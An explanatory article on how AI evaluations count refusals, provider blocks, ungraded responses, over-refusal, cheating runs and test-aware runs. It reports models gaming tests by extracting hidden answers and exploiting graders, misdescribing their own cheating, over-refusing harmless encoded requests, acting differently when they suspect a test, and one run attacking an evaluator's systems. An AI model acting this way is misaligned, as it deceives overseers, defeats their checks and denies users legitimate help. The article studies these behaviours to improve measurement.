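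"Answered-only" has no fixed meaning. In *BioDisclose*, the 26.6 percent excludes provider blocks but keeps the model's own refusals, which count as safe. *AgentHarm* excludes refusals. Excluding them for GPT-5.6-Sol would leave the 127 responses with at least some relevant content, of which 103 (81 percent) were detailed disclosures.

#### The BBQ bias score

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a widely used measure of social bias, has the same structure. It consists of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people, such as a girl and a boy who stay behind after a math class. The question might be who is bad at math, and the options are the girl, the boy and some form of "unknown". In the ambiguous version, the text gives no clue, so "unknown" is correct. The disambiguated version supplies the answer, which fits the stereotype in half of the cases.

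The score for disambiguated questions is

s_DIS = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

It runs from −100 percent, if every such answer goes against the stereotype, to 100 percent, if every one fits it. For ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues compute the same expression and multiply it by the error rate:

s_AMB = (1 − accuracy) × s_DIS

The bias score for ambiguous questions is multiplied by 1 − accuracy because a biased answer does more harm if it happens more often. This also puts the "unknown" answers back into the denominator. Every answer other than "unknown" is an error on these questions, so 1 − accuracy is the share of questions with an answer other than "unknown". The scaled score is therefore the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of anti-stereotyped ones, divided by all the questions. If a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 ambiguous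 questions, follows the stereotype on 8 and goes against it on 2, the unscaled score is 60 percent and the scaled score is 6 percent.

The disambiguated score has no such correction. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever the truth fits the stereotype and says "unknown" whenever it doesn't. It scores 100 percent, the same as a model that always gives the stereotyped answer, even when the text contradicts it. The first model is biased in which questions it answers, but it never makes a false stereotyped claim. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for answers that fit the stereotype and answers that don't, and those figures would show the difference.

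Researchers still use the score. *MASCRDM* (2026), a system for reducing risks during model training, avoids dividing by zero by setting the denominator to 1 when every answer is "unknown". A model that answered "unknown" to every disambiguated question would therefore score −100, the same as if it had gone against the stereotype every time.

### Refusals need a harmless comparison

Many bias audits drop refusals before grading, which can hide a difference in how often a model refuses prompts about different groups. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models refused none.

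When Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back in as ordinary responses, none of the seven automatic bias graders they used identified the gap in refusals. One grader, which looks for biased words, had originally scored responses about North Koreans 2.16 times as high as those about Americans. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, because "I can't assist with that request" contains no biased words. This made North Koreans look better treated, even though Llama 3.1 refused them more often.

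For another grader, the ratio rose only because the grader split "can't" into "can" and "t" and had "can" on its list of hurtful words. Refusals were also easy to miss. In a second set of prompts, a search that didn't match curly apostrophes missed 20 refusals, all about North Koreans, which would have lowered the ratio of refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias score for the answers.

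A safety test in which every request is harmful also can't distinguish a system that refuses everything from one that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because both get a perfect result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, studied this problem with encoded prompts, a common kind of jailbreak in which the attacker disguises the text. They replaced letters with look-alike characters and added instructions saying that the text was encoded. They did the same to 100 harmless requests on matching topics.

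| Model | Harmful encoded requests refused | Harmless encoded requests refused | Difference (harm gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Tülu-3-8B | 93% | 48% | 45 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 63% | 28 points |

A test with only the harmful requests would rank Llama-3.1-8B first, even though the model had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In plain text it distinguished them quite well, refusing 92 percent of the harmful requests and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Much of the change came from the instructions. When the team wrapped them around harmless requests in ordinary letters, the model refused 83 percent.

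The comparison with harmless requests also showed an improvement that was not visible in the refusal rate for harmful requests alone. Tülu 3's developers published versions of the model from successive stages of training. Between the first and last stages, the refusal rate for harmful encoded requests fell from 99 to 94 percent, a change small enough to be chance. The harm gap grew from 20 to 46 points because the model refused far fewer harmless requests.

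Refusing all text written in look-alike characters may be good policy if few honest users write that way, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. If the aim is only to measure how often harmful text gets out, refusals are safe outcomes and belong in the denominator. The comparison matters when someone takes a low failure rate as evidence that a system can identify harmful text, or compares that system with one that remains useful. Zhang and colleagues tested small models, and the size of the effect varied with the encoding, so their figures are weak evidence about the largest current systems. But the blocked puzzles in *EnigmaForge* show that filters on much stronger models can also stop a lot of harmless material.

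Zhang and colleagues also list twelve defects that they found in their measurements, six of which made models look safer than they were:

- They had at first measured refusals only for encoded text, with no plain-text baseline.
- Harmful requests alone could not reveal blanket refusal.
- The grader counted responses that merely repeated the encoded text as refusals.
- The software recorded "could not measure" as "the model did not decode the text".
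- An exact-match rule missed cases in which the model had decoded the text almost word for word.
- A check for repeated text existed but never ran in the program that produced the results.

Six of twelve is one team's count of its own mistakes, not an estimate for the field. The team plausibly explains the pattern by noting that a broken attack test usually shows no successful attacks, and nobody looks for a bug when the result is good. One defect had the opposite effect, with a grader meant to detect successful jailbreaks flagging 61 to 70 percent of responses to harmless plain-text requests.

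### Reporting results with and without safeguards

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test models both before and after adding safeguards. The test without safeguards indicates what could happen if someone bypasses them with a jailbreak, removes them by further training or steals the model. The test with safeguards indicates whether they work. A weak model can pass the test with safeguards because it has little dangerous knowledge, and the same safeguards might fail on its more capable successor.

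Outside researchers rarely have access to the version of a model without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues lacked that access, so they approximated its knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions too mild to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 percent of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. These models are old now, but the comparison shows how much two systems with similar knowledge can differ in how often they comply with dangerous requests.

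Zhu and colleagues ran a smaller check of this kind, in which the five systems scored between 85 and 100 percent on 20 ordinary biomedical questions. Claude Sonnet 5, which disclosed the least, scored 95 percent, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain its low disclosure rate.

Evaluators who can't switch off a filter can still publish the count for each outcome. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle biosecurity tasks, reports model refusals, provider blocks and runs that went ahead as shares of the same total. Its pass rate covers only the runs that returned a valid decision.

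For GPT-5.6-Sol in *BioDisclose*, the counts would be 93 requests blocked, 260 refused or safely redirected, 24 answered in general terms, 99 answered with partial details and 4 answered with a complete workflow. A reader can calculate the 21.5, 26.6 or 81 percent figure from these counts. Someone with access to the unfiltered model would have to send it the 93 blocked requests to learn the rate without the filter.

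## Responses the grader could not score

An ungraded session is more worrying than one in which the provider blocked the request to the system under test and the user received nothing. In an ungraded session, the system has already answered, but the grader has not scored the answer.

Many evaluators use a language model as the grader and send it each request and response to score. The grader's provider may run a filter that blocks this material, or the model may refuse where the evaluator's software expects a score. Dangerous text can trigger both filters and refusals, so scores may be missing not at random, with the worst failures most likely to go unscored.

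Verdicts can also be missing for mundane technical reasons. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, tested several models as graders on 300 videos. GPT-4o-mini failed to score 15 videos in one test because the account hit its credit limit, which was unrelated to what the videos showed. Qwen failed to score 14 because the files were too large, which probably made the remaining videos shorter on average. Gemini's safety filter blocked only 2 videos in the set-up the researchers went on to use, but those 2 are the most likely to have been harmful.

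### Small losses in the worst categories

The TikTok audit measures a platform rather than an AI system, but it also depends on an AI grader. Saffari and Pierri set up accounts in France, Italy and Sweden for users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40. The accounts scrolled through their feeds and searched for words linked to harmful content. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a sample of the videos as harmful or not, using eight still frames, the caption and a transcript.

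Gemini's filter blocked 64 of about 5,300 videos, or roughly 1.2 percent. It blocked 1.1 percent when the researchers uploaded whole videos instead of frames. The filter blocked about 4.8 percent of videos found through searches related to nudity, 2.6 percent of those for sexually suggestive content, and 0.7 percent of those for shocking content. It blocked almost nothing in three other categories.

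Saffari and Pierri conclude that their figures are too low for exactly the content the audit was meant to find. They are probably right, but the evidence is thin. They could categorize only 23 of the 64 blocks, using the search term that had produced each video. The other 41 came from scrolling and had no search term. The 4.8 percent therefore describes results for search terms such as "underwear", not videos that a person had confirmed to contain nudity.

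The likely error is also small. If every blocked video in the nudity searches was harmful, and half of the others were, the measured rate would be 2.4 points too low. Over the whole sample, 96 videos had no usable verdict. Counting all of them as harmful would raise the French rate from 27.0 to 28.4 percent.

Wrong verdicts were a much bigger problem than missing ones. In the 300-video trial, Gemini missed 48 of the 100 harmful videos it graded and wrongly flagged 24 harmless ones. Correcting for its errors on French videos would multiply the French rate by about 1.5, but that correction is uncertain because it is based on fewer than 100 videos. It also excludes any videos that Gemini did not grade.

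A benchmark labeled by clinicians shows more clearly what a filter removes. In *CRADLE BENCH*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) asked 15 language models to detect crises such as suicidal thoughts, rape and child abuse in 600 Reddit posts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter blocked 14 posts, or 2.3 percent.

Byun and colleagues do not list what the 14 posts contained, but it is possible to work it out by comparing Gemini's published scores for each type of crisis with the number of labels in the full test set:

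| Clinicians' label | Labels in all 600 posts | Labels in the 14 blocked posts |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse or endangerment | 40 | 6 (15%) |
| Sexual harassment | 63 | 7 (11%) |
| Rape | 73 | 7 (10%) |
| Suicidal thoughts, self-harm or domestic violence | 308 | 0 |
| No crisis | 186 | 1 (0.5%) |

The filter removed 15 percent of the child abuse labels but none of the 250 labels for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, a difference that the 2.3 percent figure does not show. (A post can have several labels.) The filter seems to have reacted to sexual content and abuse rather than to how urgently the writer needed help.

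### A judge that refused the same prompts every time

In the TikTok audit, the researchers counted the blocks from the start, but a team at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing noticed its missing verdicts only after publishing eight sets of results.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes the training of a small Portuguese language model. One of the tests is a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, in which a language model, here Claude, scores answers from 1 to 10. Claude refused to score the answers to two of the six safety prompts, whatever the tested model had written.

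The software averaged the remaining four scores and reported the result as the safety score. It did not crash, because Anthropic's service does not treat a refusal as an error. When the team searched its eight older files for the refusal marker, it found that all of them were missing scores for the same reason. The reports now show how many scores each average is based on and how often the judge refused.

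The new Manacá model averaged 9.00 on the four scored prompts. Depending on the two missing scores, its average over all six prompts could be anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3. A rival model averaged 9.75 on the scored prompts, and the other four models averaged between 1.00 and 4.75. All six models are missing scores for the same two prompts, so their averages still compare them on the same four prompts.

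The judge's refusal to score depended on the prompt, not the answer, so excluding the unscored responses in effect removes two prompts from the test without disclosing it. Reweighting can't correct this because neither prompt has any scores to weight.

Menezes and colleagues based their main safety result on a count of refusals on 218 other prompts rather than on this average, so the lost scores had little effect. An evaluator who used only the category average would have had no warning of the loss.

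### Testing the graders themselves

Tests of graders can show how often missing verdicts hide failures, since the testers know the right answer in advance.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that companies can use to screen messages to and from a chatbot. Some are specialised filters, and others are general language models given a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. The main measure is the detection rate, the share of harmful prompts that a system flags.

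One test had 1,100 harmful and 300 benign prompts. On average over five runs, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, gave no verdict on 19.7 percent of them. It refused about 224 times per run instead of answering 1 or 0, apparently treating the harmful prompt as a request to carry out. Another 46 replies per run were cut off, and 6 were unreadable.

The number of missing verdicts varied between 260 and 299 across runs with identical settings, including the setting meant to remove randomness.

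gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on a quarter of the prompts in a larger collection of jailbreaks and prompt injections (text that tries to override a system's instructions). The counts below follow from the published totals.

| gpt-oss-20b's reply | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Readable verdict | 12,503 (71.2%) | 3,474 (93.6%) |
| Written refusal | 4,741 (27.0%) | 86 (2.3%) |
| Cut off or unreadable | 322 (1.8%) | 151 (4.1%) |

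The model was almost twelve times as likely to refuse a harmful prompt as a benign one. This is direct evidence that a grader's refusals can depend strongly on the outcome an evaluator wants to measure.

Cut-off and unreadable replies show the opposite pattern here, and the difference can be much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were cut off on 27 percent of benign prompts and 5 percent of harmful prompts. An evaluator who labels all missing verdicts "grader errors" mixes losses that lower the failure rate with losses that raise it.

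#### How much the counting rule matters

Waibl and colleagues count a provider's block as a "harmful" verdict, because the provider has reported a judgement about the content. They exclude written refusals, cut-off replies and unreadable ones.

Under that rule, gpt-oss-20b flagged 61.9 percent of the harmful prompts in the first test. Counting the written refusals as "harmful" verdicts would raise that rate to about 70 percent, and counting every missing verdict as a miss would lower it to about 46 percent. Both estimates assume that all the missing verdicts were on harmful prompts, as nearly all were in the larger collection.

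The rule also changes comparisons between models. On the jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b detected 67.3 percent and the larger gpt-oss-120b detected 88.2 percent, a gap of 20.9 points when each model is scored on the prompts for which it gave a verdict. On the prompts that both scored, the gap is 18.5 points. It shrinks to 11.1 points if written refusals count as "harmful" verdicts. So up to two fifths of the smaller model's apparent weakness at detecting jailbreaks comes from leaving out prompts that it refused to process.

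The larger model's false alarm rate was also 3.6 points higher when refusals were left out. Counting refusals as "harmful" verdicts reduces that gap to 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

For Claude, whether blocks by Anthropic's classifiers count as verdicts mostly affects false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4 percent of benign prompts written in the style of jailbreaks when the blocks were counted, but 3.5 percent when they were left out. The logs for these tests did not record why each reply was missing, so Waibl and colleagues had to treat every empty reply from a Claude model as a block.

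The right way to count a screening system's refusals depends on what the surrounding software does when it gets no verdict. If it stops the message, a refusal works as a detection, and if it lets the message through, a refusal is a miss. Waibl and colleagues call a screening system that declines a fifth of its traffic unusable, which is fair for software that lets unscored messages through. Software that stops them would have caught the 29 percent of harmful prompts on which gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict, but it would also have stopped 6 percent of the benign ones. Some operators might accept that.

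### What each rule assumes

An evaluator measuring a chatbot's failures needs a different justification for excluding unscored responses, because those responses reached the user even if the grader refused to score them. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot had 1,000 sessions. The grader scored 950 of them, found 19 failures, and returned no verdict on the other 50.

| Treatment of the 50 ungraded sessions | Failure rate | Failures assumed among the 50 |
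|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 1.9% | 0 |
| Exclude | 2.0% | 1 |
| Count as failures | 6.9% | 50 |

Excluding the sessions looks neutral, but when failures are rare it is almost the same as declaring them safe. This is hard to defend if the grader refused them because of what they contained. Counting them all as failures is the more cautious choice, but the figure then depends mostly on how easily the grader takes offence. (A later section covers ways to narrow the range.)

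*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which models label jokes as harmful or safe. When Gemini returned nothing because of content restrictions, the researchers counted the empty response as a "harmful" label and called this conservative. The rule is conservative for estimating how much harmful humour there is, but it favours Gemini, the system under test, because a blocked harmful joke counts as a correct detection.

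The rule also works better on some parts of the benchmark than on others. About 86 percent of the videos are harmful, so a filter that blocked videos at random would be right about 86 percent of the time. About half of the text jokes are harmful. Even with this help, Gemini 3 Pro caught only 57 percent of the openly harmful English text jokes, compared with 90 percent for GPT-5.2.

Byun and colleagues instead count a block as an error, which they can do only because the clinicians' labels supply the right answer. They report that Gemini matched those labels exactly on 78.2 percent of the 586 posts it processed, or 76.3 percent of all 600.

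The two-point difference seems minor, but it affects the ranking. In their main results, which leave out the blocked posts, Gemini has the best recall (the share of the clinicians' labels that a model finds):

| Model | Recall over all labels | Average recall across label types |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocked posts left out | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocks counted as errors | 85.7% | 87.2% |
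| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.0% | 80.3% |

Counting the blocks as errors puts Gemini behind both rivals on the first measure and behind GPT-5 on the second. Byun and colleagues praise Gemini's recall in the main text and report these less favorable figures in an appendix. The figures for all 600 posts are the relevant ones for a service meant to notice people in danger, because the writer of a blocked post gets no response unless the service treats the block itself as an alarm.

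The figures over 586 posts better measure how well Gemini performs on the posts it can process. Even for that purpose, the other two models should have been scored on the same 586 posts, because the posts Gemini skipped may have been harder for every model. The skipped posts averaged 1.5 labels each, compared with 1.1 for the rest.

### Disputed labels

Graders sometimes give the same session conflicting verdicts. Excluding these sessions to keep only reliable data can bias the reported safety rate, because disagreement is often related to the outcome.

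Byun and colleagues also had three language models label 4,287 posts for a training set. They discarded the 106 posts on which all three disagreed and released two versions of the rest. One contains only the 3,058 posts with unanimous labels, and the other adds the 1,123 posts on which two of the three agreed.

According to those labels, 67 percent of the unanimous posts describe a crisis, compared with 88 percent of the posts with a two-to-one vote. Models can easily agree that an ordinary post contains no crisis, but they have more to disagree about when a post describes a real one, such as whether the danger is past or whether suicidal thoughts include a plan. Training a model on the unanimous posts may be sensible, but using them to estimate how common crises are would give 67 percent instead of the 72 percent in the larger version.

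In Saffari and Pierri's study, the two people who labelled videos for each country disagreed on 59 of the 300. They settled each case by discussing it, which takes time but keeps the disputed videos in the denominator.

Reviewing only some labels can itself introduce bias. In the *CRADLE BENCH* test set, an expert rechecked 131 of the 600 posts because the clinicians' labels differed from those of GPT and Claude. This probably fixed real mistakes. But the expert had no reason to recheck posts where the clinicians and both models had made the same mistake, so the review may have favoured GPT and Claude over the other models in the comparison.

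The Manacá team's main safety test has a similar weakness. A simple text check found refusals in 212 of the 218 responses to harmful prompts, leaving 6 apparent failures. Menezes and colleagues read those 6 and judged that only 1 was a real failure, which lowered the failure rate from 2.8 to 0.5 percent. They read only the apparent failures, so their review could not have raised the rate, even if some of the other 212 responses opened with a refusal and then helped anyway.

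### Inconclusive results in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when a scan is blurred or a blood sample is spoiled. They usually summarise a diagnostic test in a table with two rows, for positive and negative results, and two columns, for patients with and without the disease. An inconclusive result has no place in this table, so researchers often leave it out of the study.

In *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach to assess clinical performance of diagnostic tests*, Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012) recommend adding a third row for inconclusive results to the usual 2×2 table of test results against disease status. Their "intention to diagnose" approach counts an inconclusive result as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy.

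In studies of CT scans for narrowed heart arteries, the pooled sensitivity (the share of diseased patients whom the test identifies) was 98.2 percent when inconclusive scans were excluded and 92.7 percent when they were included. Including them therefore raised the share of diseased patients whom the scan failed to identify from about 2 percent to about 7 percent.

The table of gpt-oss-20b's replies above has the same structure, with separate rows for two kinds of inconclusive result. Building such a table requires knowing the true result for each inconclusive case. Researchers studying heart scans get this from a second, more invasive examination. Chatbot evaluators would need people to read the responses that the grader refused to score.

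IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system that US regulators approved for diagnosis, also produced inconclusive results. It examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. In the 2018 trial that supported its approval, Abràmoff and colleagues compared its results with those of expert graders. The system could not use the images from 33 of 852 patients (3.9 percent). Among the other 819, it identified 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease (87.4 percent) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5 percent).

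The trial reported the share of patients with usable images as a separate result alongside its two accuracy figures, so readers can see how often the system gives an answer and how often that answer is right.

The 33 patients were probably not a random sample. Cataracts and small pupils spoil retinal photographs, and both are more common in people who have had diabetes for a long time. These people are also more likely to have damaged eyes. Even if the disease was no more common among the 33 than among the other patients, about 8 of them would have had it. Counting those 8 as missed cases lowers the sensitivity to 84.0 percent, just under the trial's 85 percent target. A clinic can retake the photographs or send the patient to an eye specialist, so an unusable image doesn't have to mean a missed diagnosis.

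## Test runs flagged for cheating, test awareness or broken tasks

Unlike an unusable retinal photograph, a run in which an AI agent cheated has a result, and the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give it.

In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, got three very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs. METR gives a model software tasks that take skilled people different lengths of time, then fits a curve to estimate the model's chance of success at each length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%.

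METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its draft submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

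| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Each rule assumes something about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would have failed every time, which is too harsh if it cheated on a task it could have solved. Counting them as successes assumes it would have solved every task. Discarding them assumes it would have done about as well as in its other runs on tasks of similar length.

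Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, presumably because GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on every attempt. Long tasks matter most for estimating the time horizon, because it lies where the model starts to fail often. Without them, the curve depends heavily on shorter tasks, and very different curves fit those results about equally well. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

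METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. METR instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so different wording might have changed all three figures.

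### Cheating on security tasks

An experiment in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) lets us check some of these guesses. In it, 22 models tried each of 23 tasks from public hacking competitions once, for 506 runs in total. In these tasks, an agent has to find a hidden string by breaking a cipher or exploiting a weakness in a program. The agents could search the web, where other people had posted solutions. A language model, a pattern-matching program and a human reviewer then looked for cheating, such as searching for a published solution or looking for the answer in the test software's own files.

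The models passed 210 of 506 runs (41.5 percent), but they cheated in 78 of those. If those 78 don't count as passes, the rate falls to 26.1 percent (132 of 506). The models also cheated in 89 runs that they did not pass. Discarding all 167 cheating runs gives a pass rate of 38.9 percent (132 of 339).

The choice of rule changes the ranking of individual models. These are ability scores, so higher is better:

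| Model | Cheating counts as success | Cheating runs discarded | Cheating counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83% (19 of 23) | 100% (8 of 8) | 35% (8 of 23) |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% (19 of 23) | 83% (15 of 18) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% (10 of 23) | 20% (2 of 10) | 9% (2 of 23) |

Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 15 tasks and solved the other 8. Depending on how the 15 are counted, it ties with GPT-5.5, beats it, or does about half as well.

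Kouremetis and colleagues also ran every task with an instruction to solve it legitimately. Claude Opus 4.8 then solved 20 of the 23 tasks (87 percent) without cheating, including at least 12 of the 15 on which it had cheated before. Counting those earlier runs as failures had therefore badly understated its ability, while discarding them had somewhat overstated it by giving a perfect score. For GPT-5.4, discarding runs gave a score that was too low. It scored 20 percent that way, but solved 9 of the 23 tasks (39 percent) without cheating when given the instruction. Each model tried each task only once per instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's score by about four tasks.

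Across all models, the rate of clean solutions rose from 26.1 to 36.0 percent with the instruction. A sterner version, which threatened automatic failure, gave 34.4 percent. Some models still cheated under both, so these figures may slightly understate what the models could do honestly. On average, discarding the runs with cheating gave 38.9 percent, which was closer to the models' honest ability than the 26.1 percent from counting cheating as failure. Discarding runs did not give METR a similarly close estimate, because its model had cheated on the tasks that mattered most.

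Discarding cheating runs can produce a higher pass rate than counting cheated passes as either successes or failures. With the milder instruction, models passed 42.2 percent of runs when cheated passes count as successes. Discarding the cheating runs raises this to 44.3 percent, because 60 of the 90 cheating runs had failed. They may have failed so often because models are more likely to look for a shortcut when they are stuck.

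Kouremetis and colleagues report that Anthropic excluded trials in which the model cheated from the software engineering scores in its Claude Opus 4.7 system card, but didn't apply the same check to its cybersecurity tests.

The number of runs to discard also depends on what counts as cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark, Cybench, found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues counted unsuccessful attempts and any web search that named the competition, whether or not the agent found a solution. Agents without the added instruction were not told to avoid searching, and 161 of the 167 cheating runs involved the web. A pass obtained through such a search is poor evidence of hacking skill, but it is harder to justify calling the search misconduct.

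### When misbehaviour is what the test measures

Deleting runs flagged for cheating removes the cases an evaluator needs to count when measuring how often models cheat. The cheating rate in the audit would fall from 33 percent to zero, or to the rate of cheating that reviewers had missed. This could easily happen by accident if one team cleaned a set of transcripts for an ability score and another later used the cleaned set to count unsafe actions.

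Removing broken tasks can have a similar effect. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) covers tests in which models had to find hidden strings by hacking within set limits. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs. The worst case occurred on a task that UK AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve by misconfiguring it. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

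Dropping the broken task entirely would have removed the study's most alarming run. The task couldn't measure hacking skill, but the fault didn't make it acceptable to attack the evaluator, so the run should count as misbehaviour even though it is left out of the ability score.

Developers now deliberately give models impossible tasks. OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists impossible tasks among the possible blind spots of its automated behavioural audit, because models sometimes respond to them by looking for holes in the sandbox, the closed environment they run in.

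Filtering runs by the model's own account would also be unreliable. When UK AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss it either. Deleting only the runs in which a model admits to cheating would leave the other cheating runs in the data as apparently clean passes.

### Runs in which the model suspects a test

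Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes they write that the scenario looks like a test. An evaluator may reasonably worry that such a model is behaving better than it would outside a test. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in samples that showed test awareness. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a Claude system card which reports that misaligned behaviour rose moderately when Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal signal related to being in a test.

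One response to test awareness is to withhold results. Anthropic did not publish full results from three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked on the test in all of them (quoted in Willison, 2025). Another response is to use only runs without such remarks, as Anthropic did when choosing the main case studies for a 2026 study of simulated workplaces. It cautioned that this cannot rule out subtler awareness. The approach is reasonable for finding examples that are hard to dismiss as play-acting, but a rate calculated from those runs can mislead.

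A remark about testing is part of what the model did in the run, so keeping only runs without one selects on the model's behaviour, much like keeping only runs that an agent finished. In the invented example below, suspecting a test doesn't change what the model does. The model takes a harmful action less often when it stops to think, and it mentions a test only when it has stopped to think.

| What the model does | Runs | Harmful actions |
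|---|---|---|
| Stops to think and mentions a test | 300 | 15 (5%) |
| Stops to think and doesn't mention one | 300 | 15 (5%) |
| Acts at once | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| All runs | 1,000 | 110 (11%) |

The model takes a harmful action in 95 of the 700 runs without a remark, or 13.6 percent. An evaluator who compared this with the 5 percent in the other runs would conclude that the model behaves better when it knows it is in a test. In real use, the rate would be 11 percent if the model stopped to think as often as it did in the test.

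Test awareness does not reliably make models behave better. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes 560 runs of Gemini in three kinds of test. In one, Gemini had to guess a secret number and could cheat by opening the file that contained it. In another, it could blackmail an employee to avoid deletion. The third had 40 tasks where reaching a goal conflicted with ethical rules, such as completing patient records before an audit when some of the data didn't exist.

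Gemini's rate of unethical actions was only slightly lower in runs where it clearly reasoned that the situation was artificial than in all runs. The gap between aware and unaware runs would be somewhat larger, since "all runs" includes the aware ones. Gemini behaved better when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test and worse when it took it for a puzzle or role-play, but the small overall difference hid these opposite patterns. In one run it called the situation a classic ethics test, then decided it was "an incredibly clever puzzle" and manipulated the data.

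Removing the aware runs could therefore raise or lower a model's rate, depending on which interpretation is more common. Google DeepMind researchers conclude that such tests often cannot provide even a one-sided bound on misbehaviour in real use. They had no direct evidence that Gemini's beliefs caused its actions, and they studied tests on which it did unusually badly. But their finding is enough to show that the unaware runs do not always give the higher, more cautious figure.

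A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an experimental tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the model gave sensible support and did not mention grading, but the tool's output described the conversation as a scored exercise at several points. Anthropic had also expected Haiku 4.5 to suspect a test even when it didn't write this down, because the test set consisted of many variants of three scenarios.

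The filter can also distort a comparison between two models. Apollo Research found stated test awareness in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 percent from a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Removing those samples would cut nearly three times as large a share of the GPT-5.5 results. Apollo cautions that the newer model's lower figure could reflect either less frequent test awareness or awareness that is less visible.

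Some selection happens while the test is still running. The automated auditor in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) often rolls a conversation back when the model refuses or shows awareness of being tested, and tries a different approach. One test therefore produces several branches, and the study averages how often the model mentions being tested across all of them. An evaluator who scored only the last branch would discard many refusals without applying a filter.

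Anthropic's system card keeps runs in which the model showed awareness of being tested. It averages misbehaviour scores over about 4,100 investigations and scores stated awareness separately. It also counts seriously harmful actions that a model took after deciding that its situation was not real. A filter for test awareness would remove these runs, but they matter because a model that mistakes a real company's server for part of a game can do real damage.

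Real conversations are a better starting point than invented scenarios for estimating how a model behaves in real use. OpenAI takes the opening part of past ChatGPT conversations and has a new model write the next response. When it checked the method on GPT-5.5, the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 from those in real traffic, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as about 7 or 15. The method is harder to apply to agents, because a simulator has to supply the results of their actions. Evaluators will also still need invented scenarios for rare extreme situations that past conversations don't contain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises readers to consider the findings on test awareness when its tests show no failures.

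### Looking for faults only in failed runs

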